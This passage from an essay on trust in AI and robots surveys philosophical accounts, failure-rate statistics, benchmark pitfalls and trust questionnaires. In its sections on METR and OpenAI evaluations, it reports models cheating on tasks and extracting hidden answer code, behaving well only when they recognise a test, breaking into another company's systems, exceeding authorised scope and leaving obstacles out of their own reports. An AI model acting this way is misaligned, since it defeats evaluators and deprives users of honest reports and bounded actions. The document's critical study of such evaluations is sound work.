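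YouTube's recommendation system is a harder case for the account. Its function is to keep people watching, and Carter points out that it might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. It would then seem to count as perfectly trustworthy. Kelp and Simion accept this result. They say the system is trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories, just as a man can be a trustworthy gang member because he promptly carries out the killings his boss orders. They say moral norms govern how people should use the system but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

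This is consistent with the rule that trust is always trust to do something. But viewers trust YouTube to find videos worth their time, and hardly any trust it to keep them watching. Finding worthwhile videos may not be the system's function. To judge a person's trust, a researcher has to start from what that person trusts the machine to do, which may differ from the machine's function. Nyrup proposes a standard closer to this, on which an AI system's obligations come from the norms that ought to govern the human activity it takes part in. Kelp and Simion object that machines have taken over human jobs in factories without becoming subject to morality.

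They have two further arguments. One is that people often say they trust their car and would not trust the neighbour's old wreck, so the sceptics have to explain why this ordinary way of speaking is nonsense. Everett and colleagues cite some evidence that people find it natural, a preprint whose participants thought it made sense to say "I trust the AI", but not "I trust the moon". This makes it harder to call such talk "conceptual nonsense". It is less of a problem for Ryan, who can say that the drivers mean reliance, and that anyone who means more is wrong.

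The other argument is weaker than it looks. It is that AI programs now diagnose some cancers better than doctors do, and patients will lose out if they do not trust them, so a good theory must allow such programs to be trustworthy. It would be convenient if the programs could be trustworthy, but that is no evidence that they can be. Patients most need to know how often the program is right compared with the doctor, and sceptics have no objection to telling them.

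### The people behind the machine

The sceptics think that trust remains when people use machines. Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argues that AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy, and sees some merit in fears about their effect on relationships of trust in medicine. In Ryan's example, eBay bidders rely on the website to work and on its algorithms to suggest related products, but their trust, in his sense, is in eBay and its employees, whom they expect to protect them from fraud. *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics* (Carli and Najjar, 2021) describes trust in a robot as "translated trust", meaning that it derives from trust in the experts who made the robot.

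Song (2023) argues in *Network of AI and trustworthy* that AI is trustworthy when the technology is reliable and the other agents involved with it are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that such a network could still be unjust. Even if everyone in it meant well and every machine worked, the network as a whole could treat some group of people badly, as with systemic racism. The objection refutes the claim that good parts guarantee a good whole, but not the weaker claim that a user of AI has at least two trustees to think about.

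Trusting a machine and trusting its maker require different evidence. Trust in the maker is a poor substitute for knowing the machine's success rate, because an honest company can overestimate its own product and an unscrupulous one can sell a program that works very well. But a success rate describes only the version that somebody tested. It doesn't show whether next month's update will be as good, whether the company will tell customers when it finds a fault, or what it will do with their data. The company's honesty matters for all of these, and so does having a court or regulator that can hold it to account.

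It also makes sense to blame a company. A driver who says her car betrayed her is probably speaking loosely, but if the maker knew about a fault and hid it, she can say the company betrayed her and mean it literally.

### Robots that look as if they care

Placing real trust only in the company requires users to distinguish it from the machine. This may be too much to expect with social robots, which are built to interact with people, for example as companions or carers. *Should we Trust Social Robots* (Massaguer Gómez, 2025) argues that people can develop something resembling interpersonal trust in a robot that is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. The robot seems to lack the properties that either description requires, much as a stone is neither brave nor cowardly, but people trust it because they perceive and treat it as if it were trustworthy.

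Lee and See's diagram compares trust with capability, and a robot's record of giving reminders has a place on the capability axis. If Massaguer Gómez is right, its loyalty has no place there, not even at zero. Trust in its loyalty could therefore never be calibrated, and nobody could trust its loyalty too little. Strictly speaking, the man who counts on his robot's affection is mistaken about what kind of thing the robot is, which is not quite the same as overrating it. In practice the two mistakes look alike, because any trust he places in its affection is more than the robot warrants.

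Displays of emotion encourage the mistake. In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, Masotti asks readers to imagine that their car has broken down on a deserted road and two strangers offer to help, one with a warm smile and a tone of concern, the other with a blank face and a monotone. Most people would sooner trust the first, which is reasonable among humans because people who show compassion usually feel it. Similarly, a friend who apologises for gossiping and plainly feels guilty is more likely to mean her promise to stop. Chatbots can readily produce the words of a compassionate or guilty person without the feeling that makes those words informative. Masotti calls this mismatch the "Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap".

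Masotti sorts theories of trustworthiness into three families without saying which is correct. The first requires a trustee to act for the right reasons, the second to respond to the fact that someone is relying on them, and the third to be reliable because they share the trustor's values. He argues that most current AI fails all three. The companion app Replika fails the third because its makers, in his view, built it to maximise subscriptions. He allows that future systems might share their users' values. Because he tests AI against all three families, his conclusion depends less on any one theory than Ryan's does, but he does not consider the function view, on which a companion program could presumably be trustworthy at keeping people company.

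A sympathetic face may well make a care robot easier to use. But Aroyo and colleagues observe that human-like robots invite a different kind of trust than a robot arm in a car factory does. The man with the pills might begin to confide in his robot. Whether his secrets are safe would depend on what the company does with the recordings, which he couldn't judge from the robot's face.

Masotti concludes that developers must either build systems that deserve this trust or stop their systems from eliciting it. Stopping them will be difficult if Carli and Najjar are right that people cannot help attributing human features to machines. They suggest that designers look for the minimum trust a robot needs to work well, instead of trying to increase trust. This seems a better aim than making robots as lovable as possible, though the minimum will be hard to find for a companion robot, which is partly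 meant to be liked.

Massaguer Gómez thinks people should not trust social robots, at least for now, because harm might result and it might be unclear who was responsible for putting it right. This is good advice if it means that people should not expect loyalty from a robot, but it would be bad advice if it led the man to switch off reminders he needs.

### Performance trust and moral trust

Psychologists have found that people judge machines on moral grounds as well as on performance. Malle's 2025 slides, *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness*, describe a study he did with Ullman in which people sorted 41 words and phrases about trust into as many groups as they liked. Most participants (74 per cent) made at least four groups. A statistical analysis of these groupings produced five clusters, which correspond roughly to being competent, reliable, ethical, transparent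 and benevolent. Malle uses "performance trust" for trust based on the first two and "moral trust" for trust based on the other three.

Sorting words shows how people think about trust in general, but it doesn't directly show how they judge a robot. However, Malle also reports that people adjust their trust in humans, robots and AI on a particular dimension when they get evidence about that dimension. He says that about 70 per cent of people regard robots and AI as viable targets of blame. About 20 per cent decline to judge robots' moral trustworthiness, more often when the robot is simple or looks simple.

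Everett and colleagues give an example in which the two kinds of trust diverge. Autonomous weapons could be more efficient than human soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. This distrust would be hard to explain by measuring only performance trust.

These findings do not show that people are right to judge machines in this way. Moral trust, as Everett and colleagues define it, requires only that people treat the AI as a moral agent, whether or not it is one. If Ryan is correct that machines are not proper targets of blame, then the 70 per cent are mistaken even though they are the majority, and the 20 per cent who declined to answer may have understood the robot best.

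Still, some of the moral words describe conduct that researchers can test, such as being honest or staying within the scope that users have authorised. A chatbot's statements are true or false whatever its motives, if it has any. Malle breaks the ethical dimension down into representing a community's norms and updating them from feedback, and the transparent dimension into self-monitoring, explaining and truthfulness. "Caring" and "genuine" are harder to test because they refer to what lies behind the conduct, and a sceptic will say that a program can at best imitate that. A user's moral trust in a chatbot could therefore be well calibrated to its truthfulness but also depend partly on kindness that the chatbot does not have.

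### What should a researcher measure?

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its doctors trust a tumour-detection program too much or too little. Ryan would have the hospital find out how often the program is right and, separately, whether the manufacturer behaves responsibly. Simion and Kelp would also want the error rate, but would measure it against everything such a program ought to find, including tumours its designers forgot. Song would need both the error rate and the facts about the manufacturer before calling the program trustworthy. In a case like this, researchers would need much the same evidence whichever theory they accepted.

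Simion and Kelp disagree more with Ryan about a recommendation system whose function is not what its users want, or a robot with a sympathetic face. To judge the robot, Simion and Kelp would need to know what it is for. Ryan would look at its success rate and its maker, and would consider a user's belief in its goodwill mistaken without measuring anything else.

The function view needs one adjustment before it can be used to judge calibration. On this view, trustworthiness depends on how a machine performs in normal conditions, but a driver may meet other conditions. If a stationary car on a dark motorway falls outside a lane-keeping system's normal conditions, the system could hit the car and still count as trustworthy. The driver needs to know how reliable the system is in the conditions she faces. Kelp and Simion can accept this, since they deny that it is always right to trust someone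 or something trustworthy.

On all of these theories, it is a mistake to trust a machine to do something it does unreliably. Masotti notes that almost every philosopher who writes about trust treats reliability as a necessary condition. A researcher who finds that people are confident in a program that is often wrong can therefore report overtrust without first deciding whether machines can be trustworthy.

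Undertrust is harder to establish, because a person might accept that a program is accurate and still distrust it because of who made it. Researchers can largely avoid this difficulty by asking about a particular task. A doctor may have good reasons for saying that she does not trust the tumour program, but she is wrong if she says that it misses half of all tumours when it misses one in twenty.

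## How is the trustworthiness of a robot or AI system assessed?

A doctor who believes that a program misses one tumour in twenty is relying on someone's test of it, so her trust can't be better founded than that test. Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert compare the questionnaires that robot researchers use most in *Old Wine in New Bottles*, but these measure only how trustworthy people perceive a robot to be. To find out whether a robot is dependable, someone has to watch it work and count its failures.

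### Counting failures

To assess the care robot that reminded an elderly man to take his pills on 99 days out of 100, an assessor must first decide what its task is. A robot that gives the reminder at eight o'clock to an empty kitchen has succeeded if its task is to speak at that time, but has failed if its task is to make sure that the man hears. The assessor must also record the conditions, such as how noisy the flat was and which software version the robot was running.

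For an AI model, the test conditions include the harness, the software that feeds the model information and carries out its commands. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 62.7 per cent with another. Both scores are genuine, but a customer who runs the model in a third harness cannot count on getting either.

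After counting, the assessor has to allow for luck. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures occur, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

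After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the robot's failure rate is about 1 per cent, because a robot that failed on average once in every 100 reminders would still have about one chance in twenty of completing all 300 without a failure. The robot's true failure rate may be much lower, but the trials do not show that it is.

Many robot tests are far smaller. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 13.9 per cent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 per cent after 50. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses a slightly different method and calculates that a perfect score on ten trials is compatible with a true success rate as low as 72 per cent.

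Each failure also increases the number of trials needed. To conclude that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, the assessor needs about 470 trials if she sees one failure and about 630 if she sees two. *CORE-RL* (2026) points out that the number of trials rises rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. The man's robot failed once in 100 days, so its true failure rate could be as high as 4.7 per cent, or about one missed reminder every three weeks.

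All of these figures assume independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials often share an operator or a setup, and we learn less from 300 reminders in one quiet flat than from 300 in different homes. The bound also covers only failures that somebody would have noticed. Medical researchers use the same 3/n rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial checked for side effects. If the robot's log records a reminder even when the loudspeaker is broken, a log with no failures is very little evidence that the reminders were audible.

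Counting failures works badly when they are rare, because the rarer they are, the more testing is needed to measure their rate. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they match the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If no one died, the cars would need 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20 per cent would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles might be enough to assess their rate.

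A contributor to the System Safety mailing list's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion objects that nobody builds a car without taking many precautions first, so test miles should be judged by how much they add to the confidence engineers already had. This approach is more realistic, but it means the claim of safety rests largely on the earlier evidence, which outsiders may find even harder to check than a mileage count.

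Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to safety tests in which researchers try to get harmful answers out of a model. A model that gives a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through 299 prompts without giving one. Testing for rarer harms takes far more prompts. Suppose a model's rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and 520 prompts produce no harmful answer. A model with the higher rate would produce this result 0.77 times as often as one with the lower rate, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a 43 per cent chance.

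### How bad the failures are

How reliable a system needs to be depends on how much harm its mistakes cause. A reminder that comes ten minutes late should therefore carry less weight in an assessment than an instruction to take a double dose of a blood thinner, even though each counts as one failure.

Trustworthiness also depends on whether someone will catch a mistake in time. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains this for lawyers who use AI to draft documents. A lawyer can find an invented citation by looking it up, but can find that the program has left out an important precedent only by redoing the research. Two programs with the same error rate may therefore deserve quite different amounts of trust. Williams cites studies in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33 per cent of queries, but finds that existing studies do not grade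 the severity of errors or measure how easily lawyers detect them.

An average score can hide rare but severe failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, which behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent. For this reason, the paper reports safety separately instead of including it in the overall reliability score.

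Their severity scale is still rather mild. It scores a minor violation 0.25 and a severe one 1, which makes the severe violation only four times as bad. A company whose agent exposed its customers' data might well consider that thousands of times worse than a minor violation. Assessors have to choose weights like these, and they should publish them because another user's losses may be very different.

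### Consistency, robustness and stated confidence

Rabanser and colleagues argue that average accuracy leaves out much of what a user needs to know. For example, two agents that handle customers' requests might each have an accuracy of 80 per cent. The first always succeeds at 80 out of 100 kinds of request and always fails at the other 20, while the second succeeds four times out of five at every kind. A user can learn which requests not to give the first agent, but the second may fail at any request and has only a 33 per cent chance of handling the same one correctly five times in a row.

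To measure this difference, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, work out the success rate p for that task, and average (2p − 1)² over all the tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. (An agent that always failed at everything would also score 1, so consistency means little without accuracy.)

Robustness is how well performance holds up when something changes. Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions without changing their meaning, altered the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail 20 per cent of the time. They divided the accuracy under each change by the original accuracy. Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. This is a problem for anyone relying on a test, since customers will not use the test's wording. The study did not include deliberate attacks,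 and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats resistance to these as another kind of robustness.

Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent how confident it was after every task. Engineers use "calibration" to mean the match between a machine's stated confidence and its accuracy, which is different from the calibration of a person's trust. An agent that succeeds at 70 per cent of its tasks and reports 70 per cent confidence in each is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is useless for deciding which results to check, because it is the same for successes and failures. The researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that an agent reports higher confidence in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure.

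They tested 15 models released over about two years, running each task five times. Accuracy rose a good deal over that time, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA did not. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

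This is good evidence that accuracy and reliability don't always go together, but weaker evidence about how reliable agents are in general. It covers two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), with one harness for each. The models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not GPT-6 Astra.

### Faulty tests and unrealistic ones

Benchmarks can contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. On the 26 sound tasks, the agents were more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. If an answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and reports high confidence will look overconfident, and a person who rightly trusted the agent will seem to have trusted it too much.

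METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizons", which are easy to misread. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR finds out how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is one half. Its 80 per cent horizon is shorter, because models do better on shorter tasks.

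A model's 50 per cent time horizon is a poor guide to what a user can safely leave to it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours, meaning it succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person that long, and an 80 per cent horizon of 24 minutes (both figures are invented). If its success rate follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person about 35 seconds. A user who needs 99 per cent reliability would greatly overestimate the model by treating it as a two-hour model. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken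 tasks could distort the result.

Long horizons are also hard to measure. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, and METR calls its measurements above that length unreliable. Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimate of the model's horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

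| How METR scores a run with cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, and METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure. That seems right for a customer, who wants software that works rather than software that only passes the tests. But someone worried about what the model could do if it tried would be unwise to rely on the lowest figure, because a model that cheats at a task might have been able to complete it honestly.

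Even a sound test may not resemble the work people want done. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score most of them, whereas a job usually involves other people and vaguer goals. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update published in November, adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful.

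The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. But the companies chose which data to release, and their staff may give models unusual work. A hospital or a law firm would learn more from testing a model on a sample of its own cases than from the benchmarks or the companies' data.

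### Systems that recognise tests

An AI model can behave well only when it detects that it is being tested, so good test results may not show how it behaves elsewhere. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation it was in. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety document for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs of awareness of being tested than in GPT-6 Astra.

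Running more trials does not reliably expose an unsafe model that can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose such a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of trials, unless it recognises the evaluation as a test, in which case it behaves well throughout. If it never recognises the test, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of completing 50 trials without misbehaving. If it has an even chance of recognising the test, it will complete them without misbehaving slightly more than half the time, and running 5,000 trials would make almost no difference. Kaur makes a more general version of this argument.

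METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. The reasoning is sound, because a clean record is good evidence only if a bad system would have been unlikely to produce it. But it also means that no result would fully reassure outside testers. METR thinks that settling the question would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

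### Honesty and authorised scope

A system can complete its task and still do something its user would not have allowed. An agent asked to repair a database might copy the customers' records to another server because that made the job easier, or report that the repair went smoothly when it had not. An assessor can check whether the system's reports are true and whether it used only the access it was given, without settling whether a machine can be honest in the full moral sense.

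OpenAI built a test of this after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public version, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 per cent of the time. These are OpenAI's results for its own models. By the 3/n rule, if the score of 0 per cent came from 50 trials, for example, the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent.

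A good result for one version of a system does not carry over to the next. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but by the end of that month it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, Live Science reports. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. There is no suggestion that it did its tasks badly, so a customer who looked only at its success rate might have wanted it.

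OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the safety document that Mowshowitz quotes, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. This is a small fault if somebody else checks the work, but it makes every other kind of failure harder to detect if the user sees only the report.

An assessor can treat honesty and staying within scope as part of reliability, as long as she thinks of the relevant rules in advance. If the task is "repair the database, using only this server, and report any problems", she can count a false report as a failure like any other. But nobody can list everything an agent must not do, so people also want some assurance about how it behaves in situations that no test covered.

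### Evidence for people who cannot test

Most people who use a machine will never test it 300 times, so they must rely on someone else's assessment. In her 2009 lecture on audit, O'Neill calls this kind of evidence indirect. An auditor reports on how adequately others do their work. Such a report can give the people it covers a reason to perform better, and it can help outsiders decide whom to trust. O'Neill thinks that many systems of accountability fail to do one or both.

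Performance measures can make performance worse by rewarding the wrong thing. O'Neill cites Warwick Mansell's book on English schools, which describes how pressure to raise exam results distorted the education the results were meant to measure. A developer who trains a model to do well on a famous benchmark creates the same problem, because the score may rise without the model getting better at the work the benchmark represents.

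Accountability can also produce information that outsiders cannot use. O'Neill gives the example of a consent form so complicated that the patient signs without understanding it. A league table that adds up schools' exam passes is easier to read, but it gives a pass in one subject the same weight as a pass in any other. A single reliability score for an AI agent similarly gives different kinds of failure the same weight.

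O'Neill finds it striking that public trust in Britain and elsewhere fell during the decades when accountability grew. This is weaker evidence than her other points, because she also argues that polls of trust do not show who is trustworthy. If so, a fall in trust does not show that accountability failed to make institutions more trustworthy. The public may just have been unable to use the results.

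External evaluators of AI also need the company's permission. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a later METR report on Anthropic in which redactions removed some of the key findings about risk. Readers can give weight to what such reports contain, but they can infer much less from the absence of a warning.

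A certificate or official approval is useful only to someone who knows what it covers. Williams gives an example from the New York courts, whose technology division approves AI tools for judges and staff. Approval means that a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task. A judge who took approval as a sign that a tool was good at legal research would be trusting it for something nobody had checked.

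Williams also accuses legal institutions of substituting process for evidence. They do not know the tools' error rates, so they prescribe training, checklists and careful human review. These measures may well help, but lawyers cannot learn from them how often a tool is wrong, and legal aid offices and judges have to work that out for themselves.

The European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI are open to a similar objection. These voluntary guidelines set out requirements such as human oversight, technical robustness and transparency, and include a list of questions that developers can use to assess their own systems. Answering the questions may help a conscientious developer find a fault, but a customer learns little from hearing that a developer has answered them, since a careless developer can answer them too.

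Metzinger, who dismissed the idea of trustworthy machines as nonsense, has also called the guidelines ethics-washing. He accuses companies of promoting discussion of ethics to reassure the public and delay binding laws. Such motives are hard to prove, and the guidelines could be useful even if some supporters hoped to avoid regulation.

A customer can judge a certification label by how often bad systems fail to get it. Suppose that half of all systems on the market are good, and that 90 per cent of the good ones carry the label. If 80 per cent of the bad ones also carry it, a system with the label has a 53 per cent chance of being good, only slightly above the 50 per cent chance for any system on the market. If only 10 per cent of the bad ones carry it, the chance is 90 per cent. A certifier that wants people to rely on its label should therefore publish how many applicants it rejects, and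 for what faults.

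## What is missing from a study that measures trust alone?

Suppose two research teams each test a program that looks for broken bones in X-rays. Each team lets some doctors use its program for an hour and then asks how much they trust it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Both teams report a mean of 5.2. One program is right 95 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, but neither team measured this, so a reader of the two papers cannot tell which program is more accurate.

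Neither team can say whether its doctors trust the program too much. A doctor who circles 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 probably means that she trusts the program fairly well, not that she expects it to be right two times in three. So although the score of 5.2 is 70 per cent of the way from 1 to 7, it doesn't show that the doctors undertrust the accurate program by 25 points and overtrust the inaccurate one by 10. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) raises the same difficulty about questionnaires with a single question, where it is unclear whether a 3 or a 4 would have been the appropriate answer.

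Now suppose that each team adds a short explanation beside every result, and mean trust rises by 0.8 in both studies. The doctors, who are right 75 per cent of the time by themselves, respond by leaving the program an extra 100 decisions in every 1,000. If those decisions are typical ones, the doctors with the accurate program will get 20 more of them right, and the doctors with the inaccurate program will get 15 fewer right. Both papers will report that explanations increase trust, but a hospital should copy only one of them. (If the doctors were right only half the time by themselves, the explanations would help in both hospitals, so the teams also need to know how good the doctors are.)

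### Polls and surveys

Opinion polls have the same gap. O'Neill cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in the UK in which 90 per cent of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, while only 18 per cent trusted journalists to do so. Politicians did slightly better than journalists, and professors slightly worse than doctors.

This poll at least named a task, telling the truth. But the 90 per cent is the share of people who trust doctors to tell the truth, not how often people expect doctors to do so. If every respondent thought doctors told the truth 80 per cent of the time, and considered that good enough, the poll would report 100 per cent. So even someone who knew exactly how often doctors told the truth could not tell from the 90 per cent whether the public trusted them too much.

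O'Neill also objects that pollsters ask for one answer about a whole profession, though respondents have met both good and bad members of it. Someone may trust bank managers in general very little but have a lot of trust in the one who has always dealt competently with her account. These attitudes are consistent, and her judgement of that manager is the one she needs when she has money to deposit.

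Pollsters ask about trust partly because trustworthiness is hard to investigate. As O'Neill points out, untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, since a false promise fools nobody if everyone can recognise it. Commentators tend to rely on scandals instead, such as the conduct of energy company Enron's auditors. A scandal shows that some auditors were untrustworthy, but not how common such auditors are or whether their number is growing. News stories about chatbots that invent court cases are poor evidence of the chatbots' error rates for the same reason.

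International surveys of trust in AI also compare countries. Suppose one surveys 50,000 people, about 1,000 in each country, and finds that average trust in AI is 47 out of 100 in one country and 80 in another. With samples of that size, a gap of 33 points is much too large to be due to chance. A company could use the survey to learn where customers might resist its product, and a government could repeat it every year to see whether opinion was changing.

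The survey could not show that people in the second country were gullible or that people in the first were paranoid. The two publics may use different systems, or one may think of chatbots when it hears "AI" while the other thinks of factory robots. People in some places may also be more inclined to choose high numbers. A larger sample would not rule out any of these explanations. A minister who campaigned to raise the first country's score to 80 would be assuming that the AI systems sold there deserved that much trust.

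### What the questionnaires measure

Laboratory researchers usually ask about a particular system, which removes some of these problems, but their questionnaires often mix trust with beliefs about reliability. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) describes a much-cited study in which Choi and Ji measured trust in self-driving cars with three statements: that such a car is dependable, that it is reliable, and that the respondent can trust it overall. Choi and Ji adapted the statements from research on online shopping.

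*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) still measures trust alone, in an experiment about technicians who use an AI assistant. Its three items cover how trustworthy the technician or assistant seems, how comfortable the participant would feel relying on them, and how far the participant trusts the information they give. The items have a consistency score of about 0.95 out of 1. People who gave a high answer to one item tended to give high answers to the others, but the score would be just as high if every participant overrated the assistant.

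Vereschak and colleagues want researchers to keep trust separate from perceived trustworthiness, because believing that someone is trustworthy does not make a person vulnerable to them. A patient can think a surgeon is highly competent and still be unwilling to have the operation. Everett and colleagues doubt that the two can be cleanly separated, or even that they should be, because one thing people mean by trust is their assessment of how well a system performs.

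Either view works as long as readers know what the score includes. If a trust scale includes the statement "the car is reliable", a strong correlation between trust and perceived reliability is partly a correlation of that answer with itself.

Asking separate questions may not help, because participants may not make the distinctions that researchers do. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK a program's verdicts on 15 skin lesions. For each verdict, participants rated how much they trusted it and how trustworthy it seemed, and estimated its quality. Participants found it hard to tell these judgements apart. Perhaps trust in a single verdict is little more than a guess about whether it is right, which would help researchers because they can check such a guess. Another possibility is that people who answer three similar questions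 in a row, 15 times, stop trying to distinguish them.

### When a question does not apply

Questions about a robot's character cause more trouble than questions about its performance. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) asked 78 people to imagine following a robot through an office building. The robot leads them into the wrong room and spins in circles before finding the right one. A fire then breaks out, and the robot beckons them away from a lit exit sign. Each participant rated the robot on one of four sets of items, and could mark any item as not applicable to this robot or to robots in general.

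Two of the sets concerned willingness to rely on the robot and how much of the time it would, for example, function successfully. Nobody marked any of those items as inapplicable to robots in general. The other two came from a scale by Ullman and Malle. On average, participants marked 6.7 per cent of the words about being capable and reliable as inapplicable to robots in general, but 34.3 per cent of the words about being sincere and ethical. Nearly half rejected "principled". (Only 21 people saw that word, so the figure is rough.)

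The participants' reasons reveal more than the percentages. Some gave a robot high marks for honesty because they thought it cannot lie, while others gave it low marks on the moral words because they thought it has no feelings. Two such people might agree completely about what the robot is and what it will do next, yet one would appear to trust it much more.

In a second study, with 126 people, some participants read about the fire and others about a humanoid robot that plays a computer game with them. The robot promises not to freeze their spaceship, freezes it anyway, and apologises. Participants who could mark words as inapplicable to robots did so for 19.4 per cent of the sincere and ethical words after reading about the fire, but only 4 per cent after reading about the game. Both groups were asked about robots in general, so the example they read seems to have changed their idea of what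 a robot can be.

The remaining participants had to rate every item, but this made little difference to the average scores. For the robot in the fire, the average on the sincere and ethical words was 4.03 out of 7 whether or not people could opt out. With around 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the result is fairly reassuring for anyone who only wants to compare averages.

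A trust score of 4.03 is hard to interpret. The middle answer on the scale was "neither disagree nor agree", and participants chose it more often for words that many people considered inapplicable. A score near 4 could therefore come from people who trust the robot moderately or from people who think the question makes no sense. On the questionnaire that asked for percentages, participants were more likely to answer 0 per cent to items that many people had marked as inapplicable, and a researcher would read that as very low trust.

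Chita-Tegmark and colleagues would keep the moral words, because people judge some robots in moral terms, but would let participants say that a word does not apply or that they have too little information. This is good advice for anyone who hopes to compare trust with reliability later. Researchers can check the belief that a robot will function successfully 90 per cent of the time against the robot's record, but no record could show whether a person who ticked the middle box about its principles was right.

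### What the reviews found

Vereschak and colleagues reviewed 83 papers on trust, published from 2005 to the start of 2021, in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system or robot. Only 22 of the papers defined trust, and they used 11 different definitions. Among 32 papers that used questionnaires with several questions, there were 21 different questionnaires. Nineteen papers had altered the questionnaire they borrowed, eight without saying how. The same trust score may well mean different things in different papers.

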